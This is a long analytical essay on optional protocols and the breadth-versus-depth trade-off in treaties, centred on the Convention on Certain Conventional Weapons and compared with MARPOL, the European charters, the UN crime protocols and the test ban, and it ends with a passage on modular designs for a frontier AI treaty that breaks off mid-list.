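Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, shows that consensus can produce a substantive text. The parties adopted it in 1995, and most of them later accepted it. It differed from the autonomous weapons proposal in at least three ways that probably mattered. First, the United States was the only objector in early 1995, and a lone objector is easier to isolate than the half-dozen or more governments that resisted in 2026. Second, the United States changed its policy before the 1995 conference opened, whereas in 2026 it was moving the other way, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only the month before. Third, the 1995 text banned one narrow kind of device that armies did not yet rely on, whereas armies can build autonomy into many weapons, from drones to torpedoes, and campaigners say that some armed forces have already used it in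 combat.

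## Whether free choice brings in more states and weakens the rules

Whether optional parts help a treaty depends on how many governments would have refused to join if they had to accept every part, how many would have joined anyway, and whether negotiators write the same rules when they know states can decline them. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied the more general question of whether a treaty can have many members only if it requires little of them.

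### Depth and enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how much it requires states to change their behavior. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

Their reply uses an analogy with school orchestras. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Likewise, states may keep their promises because they have promised little.

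Downs and colleagues then use a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and could agree to cut it. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariff again for a while. For a 5 per cent cut, a punishment lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

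The Convention has no inspectors and no penalties for states, so if this argument is right, its protocols will require little of states, and states will avoid or break any that require more. Protocol I, the ban on undetectable fragments, fits the first prediction. The second prediction is hard to test because parties do not have to report on most of the protocols. Mathews found it unclear how well parties complied with Protocols I, III and IV. The argument also leaves out an army's fear that the enemy will use the same weapon in return, which is a kind of enforcement that matters in war.

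### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many members that promise very little or a few that promise a lot, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. Each country gains from its own pollution, while all countries share the harm. A country that stays outside a treaty enjoys the cleaner air without having to cut its own pollution, and staying outside becomes more attractive as the treaty requires more of its members.

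In a later paper, *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett (2002) somewhat relaxed the usual assumption about how rational countries behave. He found that countries will then often do better with a shallow treaty that all of them join than with an ambitious one that only some join. This is a serious argument for weak weapons rules, because a limit that every army observes may save more lives than a ban observed only by armies that never planned to use the weapon.

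Free riding should be less of a problem under the Convention than under the environmental treaties Barrett studied, because parties owe most of their duties only to each other. A state outside a protocol may still benefit if armies that have adopted the stricter rules follow them against all opponents.

Downs and colleagues gave another reason for the trade-off in a 1998 paper. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) describes their argument in order to dispute it. Suppose eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that would allow the most, and the members of a treaty vote on a single limit for all of them. If all eleven join, a majority will settle on the limit that the sixth state prefers. If only the five greenest states join, they will settle on the third state's limit, which is stricter. In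 this example, letting in less committed states weakens the rule for everyone.

Gilligan argues that this result comes from the assumption that every member must accept the same limit. In his own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. In his example, each of five states wants the others not to pollute at all. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six.

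| | Four states' emissions | Fifth state's emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Treaty without the fifth state | 1.47 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

When the reluctant fifth state joins, the treaty becomes both broader and deeper, because the other four cut their emissions further in exchange for its cut.

Gilligan acknowledges that his model is limited by its assumption that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. The fifth state therefore cannot wait for the others to sign and then benefit from their restraint, although by his figures it would be better off outside the four-state treaty than inside the five-state one. The trade-off between wider membership and stricter rules can also return when he requires all members to adopt the same limit, because that limit becomes a weighted average of what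 the members want.

The Convention partly resembles Gilligan's treaty, since its parties have different obligations. But his fifth state cuts its pollution by a third in exchange for what the others do, while a state that declines a protocol under Article 4 gives up nothing on that subject. Israel, for example, has not accepted a looser version of the incendiary weapons rules in return for something else. Within each protocol, every party faces the same text, so negotiators still have to write one rule for everybody. The option to postpone some of the 1996 standards on mines for up to nine years is closer to what Gilligan describes, since it gave reluctant states an easier version of a duty they still had to accept.

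### Five states and three protocols

This example shows the effect of requiring states to accept a minimum number of protocols. Five states, A to E, are deciding whether to join a treaty with three protocols. Each number is the net value of a protocol to a state, after subtracting the burden of complying.

| State | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
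| B | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| E | 1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

A state joins if some permitted selection has a positive total, and it chooses the selection with the highest total. Under a package, only A and B join. If states may choose any two or more protocols, A and B choose Protocols 1 and 2, C chooses 1 and 3, and D chooses 1 and 2. E stays out because its best pair is worth −1. With no minimum, each state accepts only the protocols it values, and all five join.

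| Rule for joining | States that join | Members of Protocols 1, 2 and 3 | Pairs of states sharing Protocols 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | A, B | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Any two or more | A, B, C, D | 4, 3, 1 | 6, 3, 0 |
| Free choice | A, B, C, D, E | 5, 2, 1 | 10, 1, 0 |

The two-protocol minimum leads D to accept one more protocol. With a free choice, D would accept only Protocol 1, which is worth 2 to it. Under the minimum, D also accepts Protocol 2, which is worth −1 to it, because it still has a net gain of 1. But the minimum keeps out E, which would have accepted Protocol 1 alone. In this example, there are eight acceptances with or without the minimum, but the minimum raises Protocol 2's membership from two to three and lowers Protocol 1's from five to four.

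Protocol 3 is the hardest to get states to accept, since four of the five would lose by accepting it. A and B accept it under the package only to get the other two protocols, and drop it when they can choose. C is then the only member, with no other member towards which to observe it. Requiring each state to accept at least two protocols does not help, because only C needs Protocol 3 to reach two, and C wanted it anyway.

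A weakness of the package is that it leaves out C altogether, the state that loses most from Protocol 2, presumably because it relies on the weapon concerned. If C valued Protocol 1 at 4 instead of 2, the package would be worth 1 to it, so it would join and accept limits on the weapon it most wanted to keep. Under either of the other systems, it would still skip Protocol 2. A package therefore brings in a reluctant state only if the state values something else in it enough to outweigh the loss.

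The example assumes that the value of a protocol does not depend on who else joins, but governments do care about this, often more than about anything else. A and B might see little point in Protocol 2 without C, and C might see none in being the only member of Protocol 3. The example also treats the text of each protocol as fixed, whereas negotiators trying to bring E into a package would probably weaken Protocol 3 first. Finally, it treats what governments want as fixed, although campaigns can change that. In July 1995, fifty-one members of the US Congress wrote to the defence secretary that they dreaded the day when "hundreds or thousands" of soldiers came home blind. Mathews credits this line of reasoning with turning the United States from an opponent of the blinding laser protocol into a strong supporter.

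### What a count of 211 treaties found

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets, monitoring or financial help. They estimated how each feature related to the number of countries that had ratified by 2006, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

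| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | About seven and a half times as many |

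Bernauer and colleagues found that specific targets discouraged countries from joining treaties, as the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership predicts, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. They conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had specific targets, monitoring and enforcement, and 164 countries had ratified it. It also provided money for developing countries to replace the chemicals it restricted.

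I would put limited weight on the results for monitoring and enforcement. As Bernauer and colleagues point out, these provisions may be so weak in practice that no government fears them, and their yes-or-no coding does not distinguish weak provisions from strong ones. The sample also includes only concluded treaties. If the most demanding proposals failed in negotiation, their absence will make it look as if demanding rules deter few states. Treaties with their own secretariats have fewer members, which may even support the trade-off, since the researchers suspect that such treaties are more ambitious.

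The seven-fold difference for help to developing countries is too large to dismiss, though part of it probably arises because negotiators offer help in treaties that poor countries are meant to join. Protocol V, on explosive remnants, is the Convention's only protocol built largely around helping affected countries, yet fewer states have accepted it than rules on any of the other four subjects. That may be partly because it promises help only "as necessary and feasible" and is the newest protocol.

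Studies of trade agreements give a mixed picture as well. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth exists when states first make an agreement, because a large group wants more varied things, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes the depth states promise on paper from the depth shown in their behaviour. Bernauer and colleagues measured only depth on paper, and nobody has measured depth in behaviour for the Convention.

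### How the Convention grew

The Convention has let states choose which protocols to accept from the start, but this was not enough to bring them in quickly. Mathews counts 29 parties at the end of 1991, more than ten years after the Convention opened for signature, and 56 at the end of 1995. The depositary's record gives the date each of today's 128 parties joined. The table leaves out East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which joined early and no longer exist.

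| Period | States that joined | Total at the end | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1983 | 20 | 20 | 10.0 |
| 1984–1991 | 9 | 29 | 1.1 |
| 1992–1995 | 27 | 56 | 6.8 |
| 1996–2000 | 27 | 83 | 5.4 |
| 2001–2010 | 31 | 114 | 3.1 |
| 2011–2024 | 14 | 128 | 1.0 |

Mathews calls the Convention of the 1980s "a neglected treaty". Many developing countries thought it too weak to be worth ratifying, while several military powers did not want it to bind them. The right to choose protocols could attract only the military powers, by letting them join without a protocol they disliked, as France did in 1988. It could not attract states that wanted stronger rules, since it only allowed them to accept fewer.

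Weak rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of parties nearly doubled between 1991 and 1995 while the rules stayed the same. Five of the 27 new parties were successor states of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia that inherited the treaty. For the others, the most important change was probably the growing attention to landmines. The Red Cross had revived some interest in the convention with expert meetings on blinding lasers from 1989 to 1991. In 1992 several organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, when mines were estimated to kill or badly injure up to 27,000 people a year. In 1993 France asked for a review conference.

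The dates suggest that some states joined to take part in that conference. It opened on 25 September 1995, and the treaty takes effect for a new party six months after it joins, so a state had to join by about 25 March to be a full party on the first day. Italy, Belgium, Britain, Ireland, Israel and the United States all joined between 20 January and 24 March, and the next state, Malta, joined on 26 June. The American government had given the conference as a reason for joining, and the other five may well have been working to the same deadline.

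Four of these six states accepted all three protocols, so the option to leave one out could have mattered only to Israel and the United States, which are among the states whose membership mattered most. The effects of the campaign and the conference are hard to separate, since the campaign helped bring the conference about. The end of the Cold War probably helped too, but the dates don't show by how much. I think states joined mainly because they expected the rules on mines to change, and free choice removed an obstacle for a few of them.

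The conference also offers the best evidence on whether free choice weakened the rules. About twenty states wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines when the review began, and about forty did by the end. Several military powers refused, and a third group favoured a ban but accepted that it would never get consensus. After two extensions, the parties agreed on the stricter but still limited protocol of May 1996, which the Red Cross called "woefully inadequate". If optional acceptance had been the only rule, the forty could have adopted a ban as a new protocol without the others. The need for consensus prevented this, so it probably weakened the text more than the freedom to decline it did.

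### Weapons treaties without options

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines then wrote their own treaty, which governments finished in September 1997, about sixteen months after the amended mines protocol. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids states to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and it allows no reservations. By 30 June 2001 it had 117 parties, according to Mathews, compared with 85 for the Convention and 59 for the amended protocol.

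States took the same route with cluster munitions. Frustrated with the Convention, a group led by Norway started separate talks in February 2007 and adopted a ban in May 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* (2017). Nine years later the ban had 102 parties. The Convention had about thirty nine years after its own adoption, though there were fewer states then and the Cold War was still going on.

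The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has done better than any of them. It requires members to destroy their stocks and admit international inspectors, yet Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only members of the United Nations outside it. Two of its features fit the theories. Inspections give members some assurance that others are complying, and members may not trade certain chemicals with states outside the treaty, which gives those states a reason to join. The five permanent members of the Security Council also joined, which shows that a demanding package need not drive the great powers away. They had probably come to see chemical weapons as less useful than mines, though, which would have made the ban easier to accept.

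These comparisons do not isolate the effect of free choice. Each of the three treaties covers one kind of weapon, so in that respect it is more like a single protocol than the whole Convention. A state can join the mine ban but not the cluster munitions ban, just as it can accept Protocol IV but not Protocol V, and it does not have to join a minimum number of these treaties. The mine and cluster bans differ from the protocols mainly in that opponents could not veto the text and states cannot weaken their obligations with reservations when they join.

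The military strength of a treaty's members matters as well as their number. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have refused to join the mine ban but accepted the amended mines protocol, and the Arms Control Association counts them among the world's major current or past producers of mines. South Korea has also accepted the protocol but not the ban, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The mine ban has more members and stricter rules, but the amended protocol binds armies that the ban does not.

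The protocol seems to have required changes from these armies too. China, Pakistan and Russia used the option to postpone some of the technical standards, which they probably would not have needed to do if their mines had already met those standards. The change was smaller for the United States, which had wanted many of the improvements itself. Mathews concluded that the two treaties complement each other and regretted that some campaigners were hostile to the Convention. He also reports that governments which had joined the ban were asking why they needed the Convention as well, so the stronger treaty may have reduced the weaker one's membership.

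### The European withdrawals

Five European states left the mine ban treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made them fear an attack. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. The notice period is six months, half as long as the Convention's, so all five had left by the end of February 2026. A state that is at war when its notice runs out must remain a party until the war ends. This rule would have prevented Ukraine from leaving during the war. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

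All five remain parties to the amended mines protocol. Russia and Belarus are also parties, so it applies between them and the states most worried about invasion. The Finnish and Polish armies may now make, store and lay anti-personnel mines again, but they must follow the amended protocol's rules on detectability, self-destruction, fencing and clearance. The five states also remain subject to the general rules against indiscriminate attacks.

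If the mine ban had been the only treaty on the subject, these states would now have no detailed rules on mines. The weaker treaty limited the damage, but it may also have made leaving the ban easier, since governments could tell their critics they would still follow the law of war. The public record does not show whether any of them would have stayed without the weaker treaty, and the threat from Russia seems a sufficient motive by itself.

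The withdrawals also show that a rule's depth can change while its text stays the same. When the Baltic states and Poland joined the mine ban, they did not expect to need mines, so giving them up changed little. After 2022 they would have laid or at least stored mines without the treaty, so the same ban had become deep. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating a treaty's depth from the situation when states signed it, which would miss this change. Their wider argument does fit the case, because the ban had become much more demanding without enforcement to match.

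The mine ban treaty allows no reservations and has no optional parts, so a state that wanted to mine its eastern border had to withdraw entirely, which also ended its duties under the treaty to clear land and help victims. A treaty with optional parts might have kept those duties in force. But it might also have let the same governments decline the ban on using mines from the beginning, and they observed that ban for more than ten years.

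*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which narrow, deep agreements last a long time and broad, shallow ones are short-lived. This theory fits weapons treaties less well, because states have so far left the demanding treaties. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025, while no state has withdrawn from the Convention in more than forty years. The Convention asks little of states, so they have little reason to leave it.

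### Whether weak rules delay stronger ones

Critics of the Convention think its weak rules hold back a stronger treaty by taking up the time and attention it would need. Moyes (2021), in *The CCW and the history of controlling conventional weapons*, written for the campaign group Article 36, argues that consensus guarantees that the Convention will "fall to the lowest common denominator". He thinks the Convention is useful for keeping states talking, but that real legal limits will probably have to come from elsewhere. He complained at the time that a handful of states had blocked any new discussion of incendiary weapons at the 2021 review conference.

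The history of mines supports this argument only to a limited extent. The review of the mines protocol took 27 months, from the first expert meeting in February 1994 to May 1996, and during that time some governments could present the talks as their answer to the problem. But the number of states in favour of a ban doubled during the review, and Mathews traces the campaign that produced the 1997 treaty to disappointment with the review's result. The weak protocol may therefore have led to the strong treaty sooner.

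Incendiary weapons are a better example for the critics. States proposed restricting or banning them in 1974, but the 1980 protocol stopped well short of a ban and has not changed since. No group of governments has started separate talks, as some did on mines and cluster munitions. One reason may be that a government criticised over incendiary weapons can point to a protocol it has accepted. Another possible reason is that these weapons have never attracted a campaign as large as the one against landmines. If so, a stronger treaty might not exist even if the protocol had never been written.

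Supporters of strong rules have also blocked weak ones. In November 2011 the United States backed a sixth protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, arguing that it would limit the stocks of states that were never going to join the 2008 ban. Around fifty governments, many of them members of the ban, opposed the protocol because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable, and the conference dropped it. The 2008 ban remained the only treaty on the subject. As a result, Russia, the United States and other large holders outside the ban still have no treaty limits on cluster munitions beyond the general law of war, and both Russia and Ukraine have used these weapons heavily since 2022. The 2011 protocol probably would not have restrained either of them, since it would have left their newer munitions legal.

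## How other treaties limit the choice of obligations

The Convention requires a state to accept at least two protocols but does not specify which. Other treaties make particular parts compulsory or set a minimum for each subject, and some have optional parts with no minimum. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty offers no choice of obligations and cannot enter into force until every state on a list has ratified it. Each rule excludes certain selections, and participation records show how many states accept only the minimum.

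### Compulsory annexes on ship pollution

MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, dates from 1973 and has an annex for each kind of pollution. Every party must accept Annex I, on oil, and Annex II, on chemicals carried in bulk. A state may decline any or all of Annexes III, IV and V, which cover packaged harmful substances, sewage and rubbish, according to the treaty text in the University of Oregon's International Environmental Agreements Database Project. A separate 1997 protocol added Annex VI, on air pollution.

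MARPOL's compulsory core prevents a state from joining only for the easy parts, but it also delayed the treaty, including its rules on oil. Some governments could not solve the technical problems raised by Annex II, which covers chemicals. A history by the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), quoted by the IEA Database Project, describes this as "a major obstacle" to ratification. In 1978 the negotiators kept Annex II compulsory but postponed it until three years after the treaty took effect. MARPOL entered into force in October 1983.

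Directemar (2017), Chile's maritime authority, reproduces the IMO's count of parties from around the end of 2017:

| Annex | Subject | Parties | Share of the 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Oil, bulk chemicals | 155 | 100% |
| III | Packaged harmful substances | 147 | 95% |
| IV | Sewage | 141 | 91% |
| V | Rubbish | 152 | 98% |
| VI | Air pollution | 89 | 57% |

Since 152 of the 155 parties had accepted Annex V, at most three had accepted only the compulsory annexes. More had joined on those terms. Australia, the Bahamas and Belgium declined all three optional annexes when they joined, according to declarations reproduced by the legal database i-law, and Belgium wrote that it did "not yet" accept them. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that all three later accepted the sewage annex, Belgium in 1996, Australia in 2004 and the Bahamas in 2017. Under the Convention, by contrast, only France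 and the United States have later accepted an original protocol that they left out on joining.

Part of the explanation may be that a state joining MARPOL without making a declaration is bound by Annexes III to V by default, whereas a state joining the Convention must name the protocols it accepts. Annex VI has no such default, because states must accept the 1997 protocol separately, and a far smaller share of parties did so. The comparison is rough, since Annex VI took effect only in 2005 and its limits on fuel and engines cost shipowners more than the rules on rubbish.

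MARPOL also makes it less useful to decline an annex. Parties must apply its requirements to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that those ships get no better treatment, and a state that has declined an annex counts as a non-party for that annex. Its ships can therefore face the same rules in foreign ports as everyone else's. The Convention could hardly copy this clause, because armies, unlike ships entering a foreign port, do not have to submit to inspection by an opponent.

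### Thresholds and votes in MARPOL

To enter into force, MARPOL needed acceptance by fifteen states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and each optional annex must meet the same condition separately. The tonnage condition delayed the sewage annex for years. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, fifteen states had accepted the annex by October 1983, but it took effect only on 27 September 2003. Norway's acceptance on 26 September 2002 apparently brought the total past half of world tonnage. By then, 88 of today's 149 parties had accepted the annex. Several countries with large shipping registers, including Liberia, Singapore and the Bahamas, joined only after it was in force.

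A tonnage threshold guarantees that the rule covers many of the relevant ships. No single country can block the rule, because enough other countries with large fleets can accept it instead. For example, the sewage annex took effect even though the United States has never accepted it.

Voting rights give states another reason to accept Annex VI, one that has little to do with clean air. Any IMO member could vote on the draft of the Net-Zero Framework, a set of climate rules for shipping, but only parties to Annex VI may vote on adopting it if there is no consensus. Qatar voted against the draft in April 2025 and joined Annex VI on 4 September 2026, according to ENGINE's *Qatar accedes to MARPOL Annex VI* (2026). Its membership takes effect three months later, on the day the IMO had provisionally set for the resumed adoption session.

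Qatar was the sixth state to join since the IMO adjourned that session in October 2025, after Costa Rica, Oman, Lebanon, Somalia and Bahrain, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. In the nearly eight years before the adjournment, about two or three states joined each year. The database does not record motives, and some of the six may simply want the existing rules. But voting rights can attract governments that hope to stop a treaty from becoming stricter, so a rise in acceptances does not always show support.

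### A core list in the European Social Charter

The Council of Europe's *European Social Charter (Revised)* (1996) lets states choose which social rights to accept. Article A requires a state to accept at least six of nine core articles, which cover subjects such as collective bargaining, social security and the protection of children. The state must also accept enough other provisions to reach a total of 16 of the 31 articles or 63 of the 98 numbered paragraphs.

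Requiring each state to accept at least six of the nine core articles prevents it from reaching the minimum with the least important rights, but leaves it free to omit any three of the core articles. Any two parties still share at least three core articles, because each can omit at most three. In general, if every state must accept at least *k* parts out of *n*, any two states share at least 2*k* − *n* parts. The Convention's minimum of two protocols guaranteed one shared protocol when there were three to choose from, but guarantees none now that there are five. The minimum would have to be three to restore the guarantee, or four if the parties adopted a sixth protocol.

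States bound by the Charter have less need to accept the same articles than states at war do, because each government owes these duties mainly to people on its own territory. A worker in Portugal is no worse off if Georgia has accepted different articles.

The number of paragraphs states accept varies widely. France and Portugal accepted all 98, while Georgia and Moldova appear to have joined with the minimum of 63. *The Reykjavík Declaration*, an article on the Charter's place in European human rights law, points out that the "à la carte" system lets states accept the provisions they already comply with. The hope is that they will then bring their law into line with the rest and accept more. Some states do, such as Malta, which accepted further provisions in March 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Andorra said on signing in 2000 that some articles would be difficult to ratify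 immediately, and four years later it ratified the Charter, accepting a selection of its provisions.

The Charter has two other rules that the Convention lacks. A state bound by the original Charter of 1961 cannot drop commitments by joining the revised version, since it must accept at least the corresponding provisions. The minimum also still applies after ratification. A party may withdraw from single articles or paragraphs after five years, but it must still meet the minimum and keep enough of the core provisions.

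### Minimums for each subject

The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, adopted by the Council of Europe in 1992, regulates more closely how a state balances its selection. The general principles in Part II apply to all of a country's regional or minority languages. Part III lists specific measures. For each language that a state nominates for Part III, it must choose at least 35 paragraphs or sub-paragraphs, including at least three each on education and culture, and at least one each on courts, public administration, the media, and economic and social life.

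These quotas account for only ten of the 35 choices. They stop a government from offering theatre subsidies and broadcasts while leaving out schools, but they do not stop it from choosing the mildest measure in each field. Many provisions list options of differing strength, so that on primary schooling a state can promise teaching in the language, or only lessons in it for families who ask. States can thus choose an easier version of a duty, whereas the Convention would let them decline it altogether.

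Some selections are close to the minimum. When Britain ratified in 2001, it accepted 52 provisions for Welsh, 39 for Scottish Gaelic and 36 for Irish, the last only one more than required. The differences probably reflect how much support each language already had, since Welsh had by far the most developed schools and broadcasting.

France signed the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages in 1999 with a list of 39 provisions but has never ratified it. Its Constitutional Council found none of the 39 unconstitutional and observed that most merely recognised what France was already doing. It objected to the general principles in the preamble and Part II, which implied special rights for groups of speakers within particular territories. Being able to choose provisions could not help France, because every state must accept the part to which the Constitutional Council objected. The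 charter has about 25 parties, little more than half of the Council of Europe's members.

### Protocols with no minimum

The United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, adopted in 2000, has three protocols, on human trafficking, migrant smuggling and illicit firearms. All three are optional, but a state must be a party to the main convention to accept any of them. The convention contains the common rules on extradition, mutual legal assistance and the seizure of criminal assets, so a state cannot take on a protocol's specialised duties without also accepting the rules for carrying them out.

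By the mid-2020s the main convention had over 190 parties, the trafficking protocol over 180, the smuggling protocol about 150 and the firearms protocol about 120. Because protocol parties must also belong to the convention, at most about ten states can have joined only the convention. Participation is lowest for the firearms protocol, which requires states to have guns marked, keep records and license exports. The United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, are not parties to it. Because states did not have to accept a minimum number of protocols, they could decline that one and still join the rest, and many did.

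Almost every state is a party to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war. Any party may also join the three later protocols, again with no minimum number. The first two, of 1977, extended the rules for international and civil wars, and the third, of 2005, added a red crystal to the red cross and red crescent as a protective emblem. About 175 states have accepted the first, about 170 the second and about 80 the third.

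France was free to accept the protocols in any order, and it accepted the one on civil wars in 1984 and the one on international wars only in 2001. The United States and Israel have accepted only the emblem protocol, the least demanding of the three. India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not accepted the protocol on international wars either, so several states that have fought recent wars are not parties to it.

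These totals do not show that states prefer light obligations. The emblem protocol requires very little but has by far the fewest parties, probably because most governments had no difficulty with the older emblems and saw no need for a new one. Some states that accepted only the minimum number of protocols under the Convention also left out Protocol I, which is undemanding.

### Waiting for named states

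States must accept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 as a whole. It takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, which had taken part in the final negotiations and possessed nuclear power or research reactors. This requirement prevents any of the 44 from being bound while a rival remains free to test, but it also lets each of them delay the treaty for everyone by not ratifying. The Convention's drafters avoided that risk in 1980 when they declined to require the permanent members of the Security Council to ratify first.

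India objected to being on the list and blocked consensus on the text in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. India, Pakistan and North Korea still have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. At the last report, some 178 states had ratified the treaty, but it was still not in force because it lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 listed states.

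The treaty has been useful despite the clause. Its preparatory commission built a worldwide network of monitoring stations that detected North Korea's nuclear tests, and no other country announced a test from 1999 to 2025. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. A state that wants to keep the option of testing, and whose ratification the clause requires, can therefore block inspections in every other country by not ratifying.

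### The design choices side by side

The table compares these rules with the Convention's. The Convention, MARPOL, the Social Charter and the Geneva protocols have no article on reservations, so the general law of treaties governs reservations to them.

| Treaty | Compulsory core | Minimum number | Limits on combinations | Entry into force | Reservations | Can a state leave one part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
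| The Convention | General articles, no weapons rules | Two protocols | None | 20 states, and 20 for each protocol | No article | Yes, apparently even below two |
| MARPOL | Annexes I and II | None beyond the core | None | 15 states with half of world tonnage, and the same for each optional annex | No article, but an annex binds in its entirety | Yes, an optional annex after five years |
| European Social Charter (revised) | General aims | 16 articles or 63 paragraphs | Six of nine core articles | Three states | No article | Yes, down to the minimum |
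| Minority languages charter | General principles in Part II | 35 provisions per nominated language | Quotas in six fields | Five states | Only to four paragraphs of the principles | No |
| Organised crime convention | The main convention | None | No protocol without the convention | 40 states, and 40 for each protocol | Express right to opt out of dispute settlement | Yes |
| Geneva additional protocols | The 1949 Conventions | None | No protocol without the Conventions | Two states for each protocol | No article | Yes |
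| Nuclear test ban | Everything | Not applicable | Not applicable | 44 named states | None to the treaty's articles | No |

Only the Convention sets a minimum without also specifying some of the substantive rules that a state must accept. With a compulsory core like MARPOL's, it would have had fewer members. If Protocol I and either version of the mines protocol were compulsory, up to sixteen of the 128 parties could not have joined on their present terms. Making Protocol III compulsory would exclude eleven, including Israel, South Korea and Türkiye, and would have kept the United States out in 1995.

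Another of MARPOL's rules might have had much smaller drawbacks for the Convention. MARPOL allows most technical changes to an annex to take effect without each party ratifying them. Such a change binds any party that does not object, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of world tonnage, object first. A state that joins after an amendment has met the conditions for taking effect accepts the annex as amended. Under such a rule, no state could have accepted only the 1980 mines protocol once the stricter version was in force, and fewer pairs of states would now have no mines rules in common.

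That rule would be harder to apply to weapons. An army may have to replace its stocks when a mines rule changes, and many parliaments insist on approving new military obligations. Even for ships, the procedure troubled Costa Rica, which joined MARPOL in November 2025 with a reservation that substantive amendments would take effect there only after approval under its constitution, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The rule about joining late is less of a problem, because a state that has accepted neither version can read the current one before it decides.

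## What optional modules would mean for a frontier AI treaty

Governments have not negotiated a treaty on frontier AI, but researchers have drafted several. Some drafts are modular, like the weapons Convention. Others would bind every member to the same strict limits from the start. The choice matters more for AI than it did for weapons in 1980, because some AI rules would achieve little if one powerful state stayed out.

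### What the proposals make compulsory

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues for the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a modular treaty. Members would agree on objectives, principles and a regular conference of the parties. Detailed duties would come in protocols, which states would negotiate and sign individually. The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to AI tools, the sharing of economic benefits, military uses and public safety. It sets no minimum number of protocols that members must accept, so under this outline a state could join without accepting any.

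The paper would give early priority to public safety, with a protocol that sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose worldwide:

- Negligible risk: no common rules apply.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence that meets global standards, which could include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model.
- Tolerable risk: only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
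- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist.

A party would have to enforce these rules wherever it has effective control and cooperate with verification. A core group could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it should eventually apply to every country, because a dangerous system in one country would put all the others at risk. That is hard to achieve with protocols that states sign individually, and incentives for joining are among the questions the paper leaves open.

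Framework conventions usually begin with vague obligations, and states fill in the details later through protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favour a hybrid that would cover a wide range of AI issues but contain specific obligations from the start where states already agree.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted the opposite kind of treaty. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a state would accept everything or stay out. The main duties concern four things:

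- Training: nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations (basic calculations by a computer) to train a model, and any run above 10²² needs approval and monitoring.
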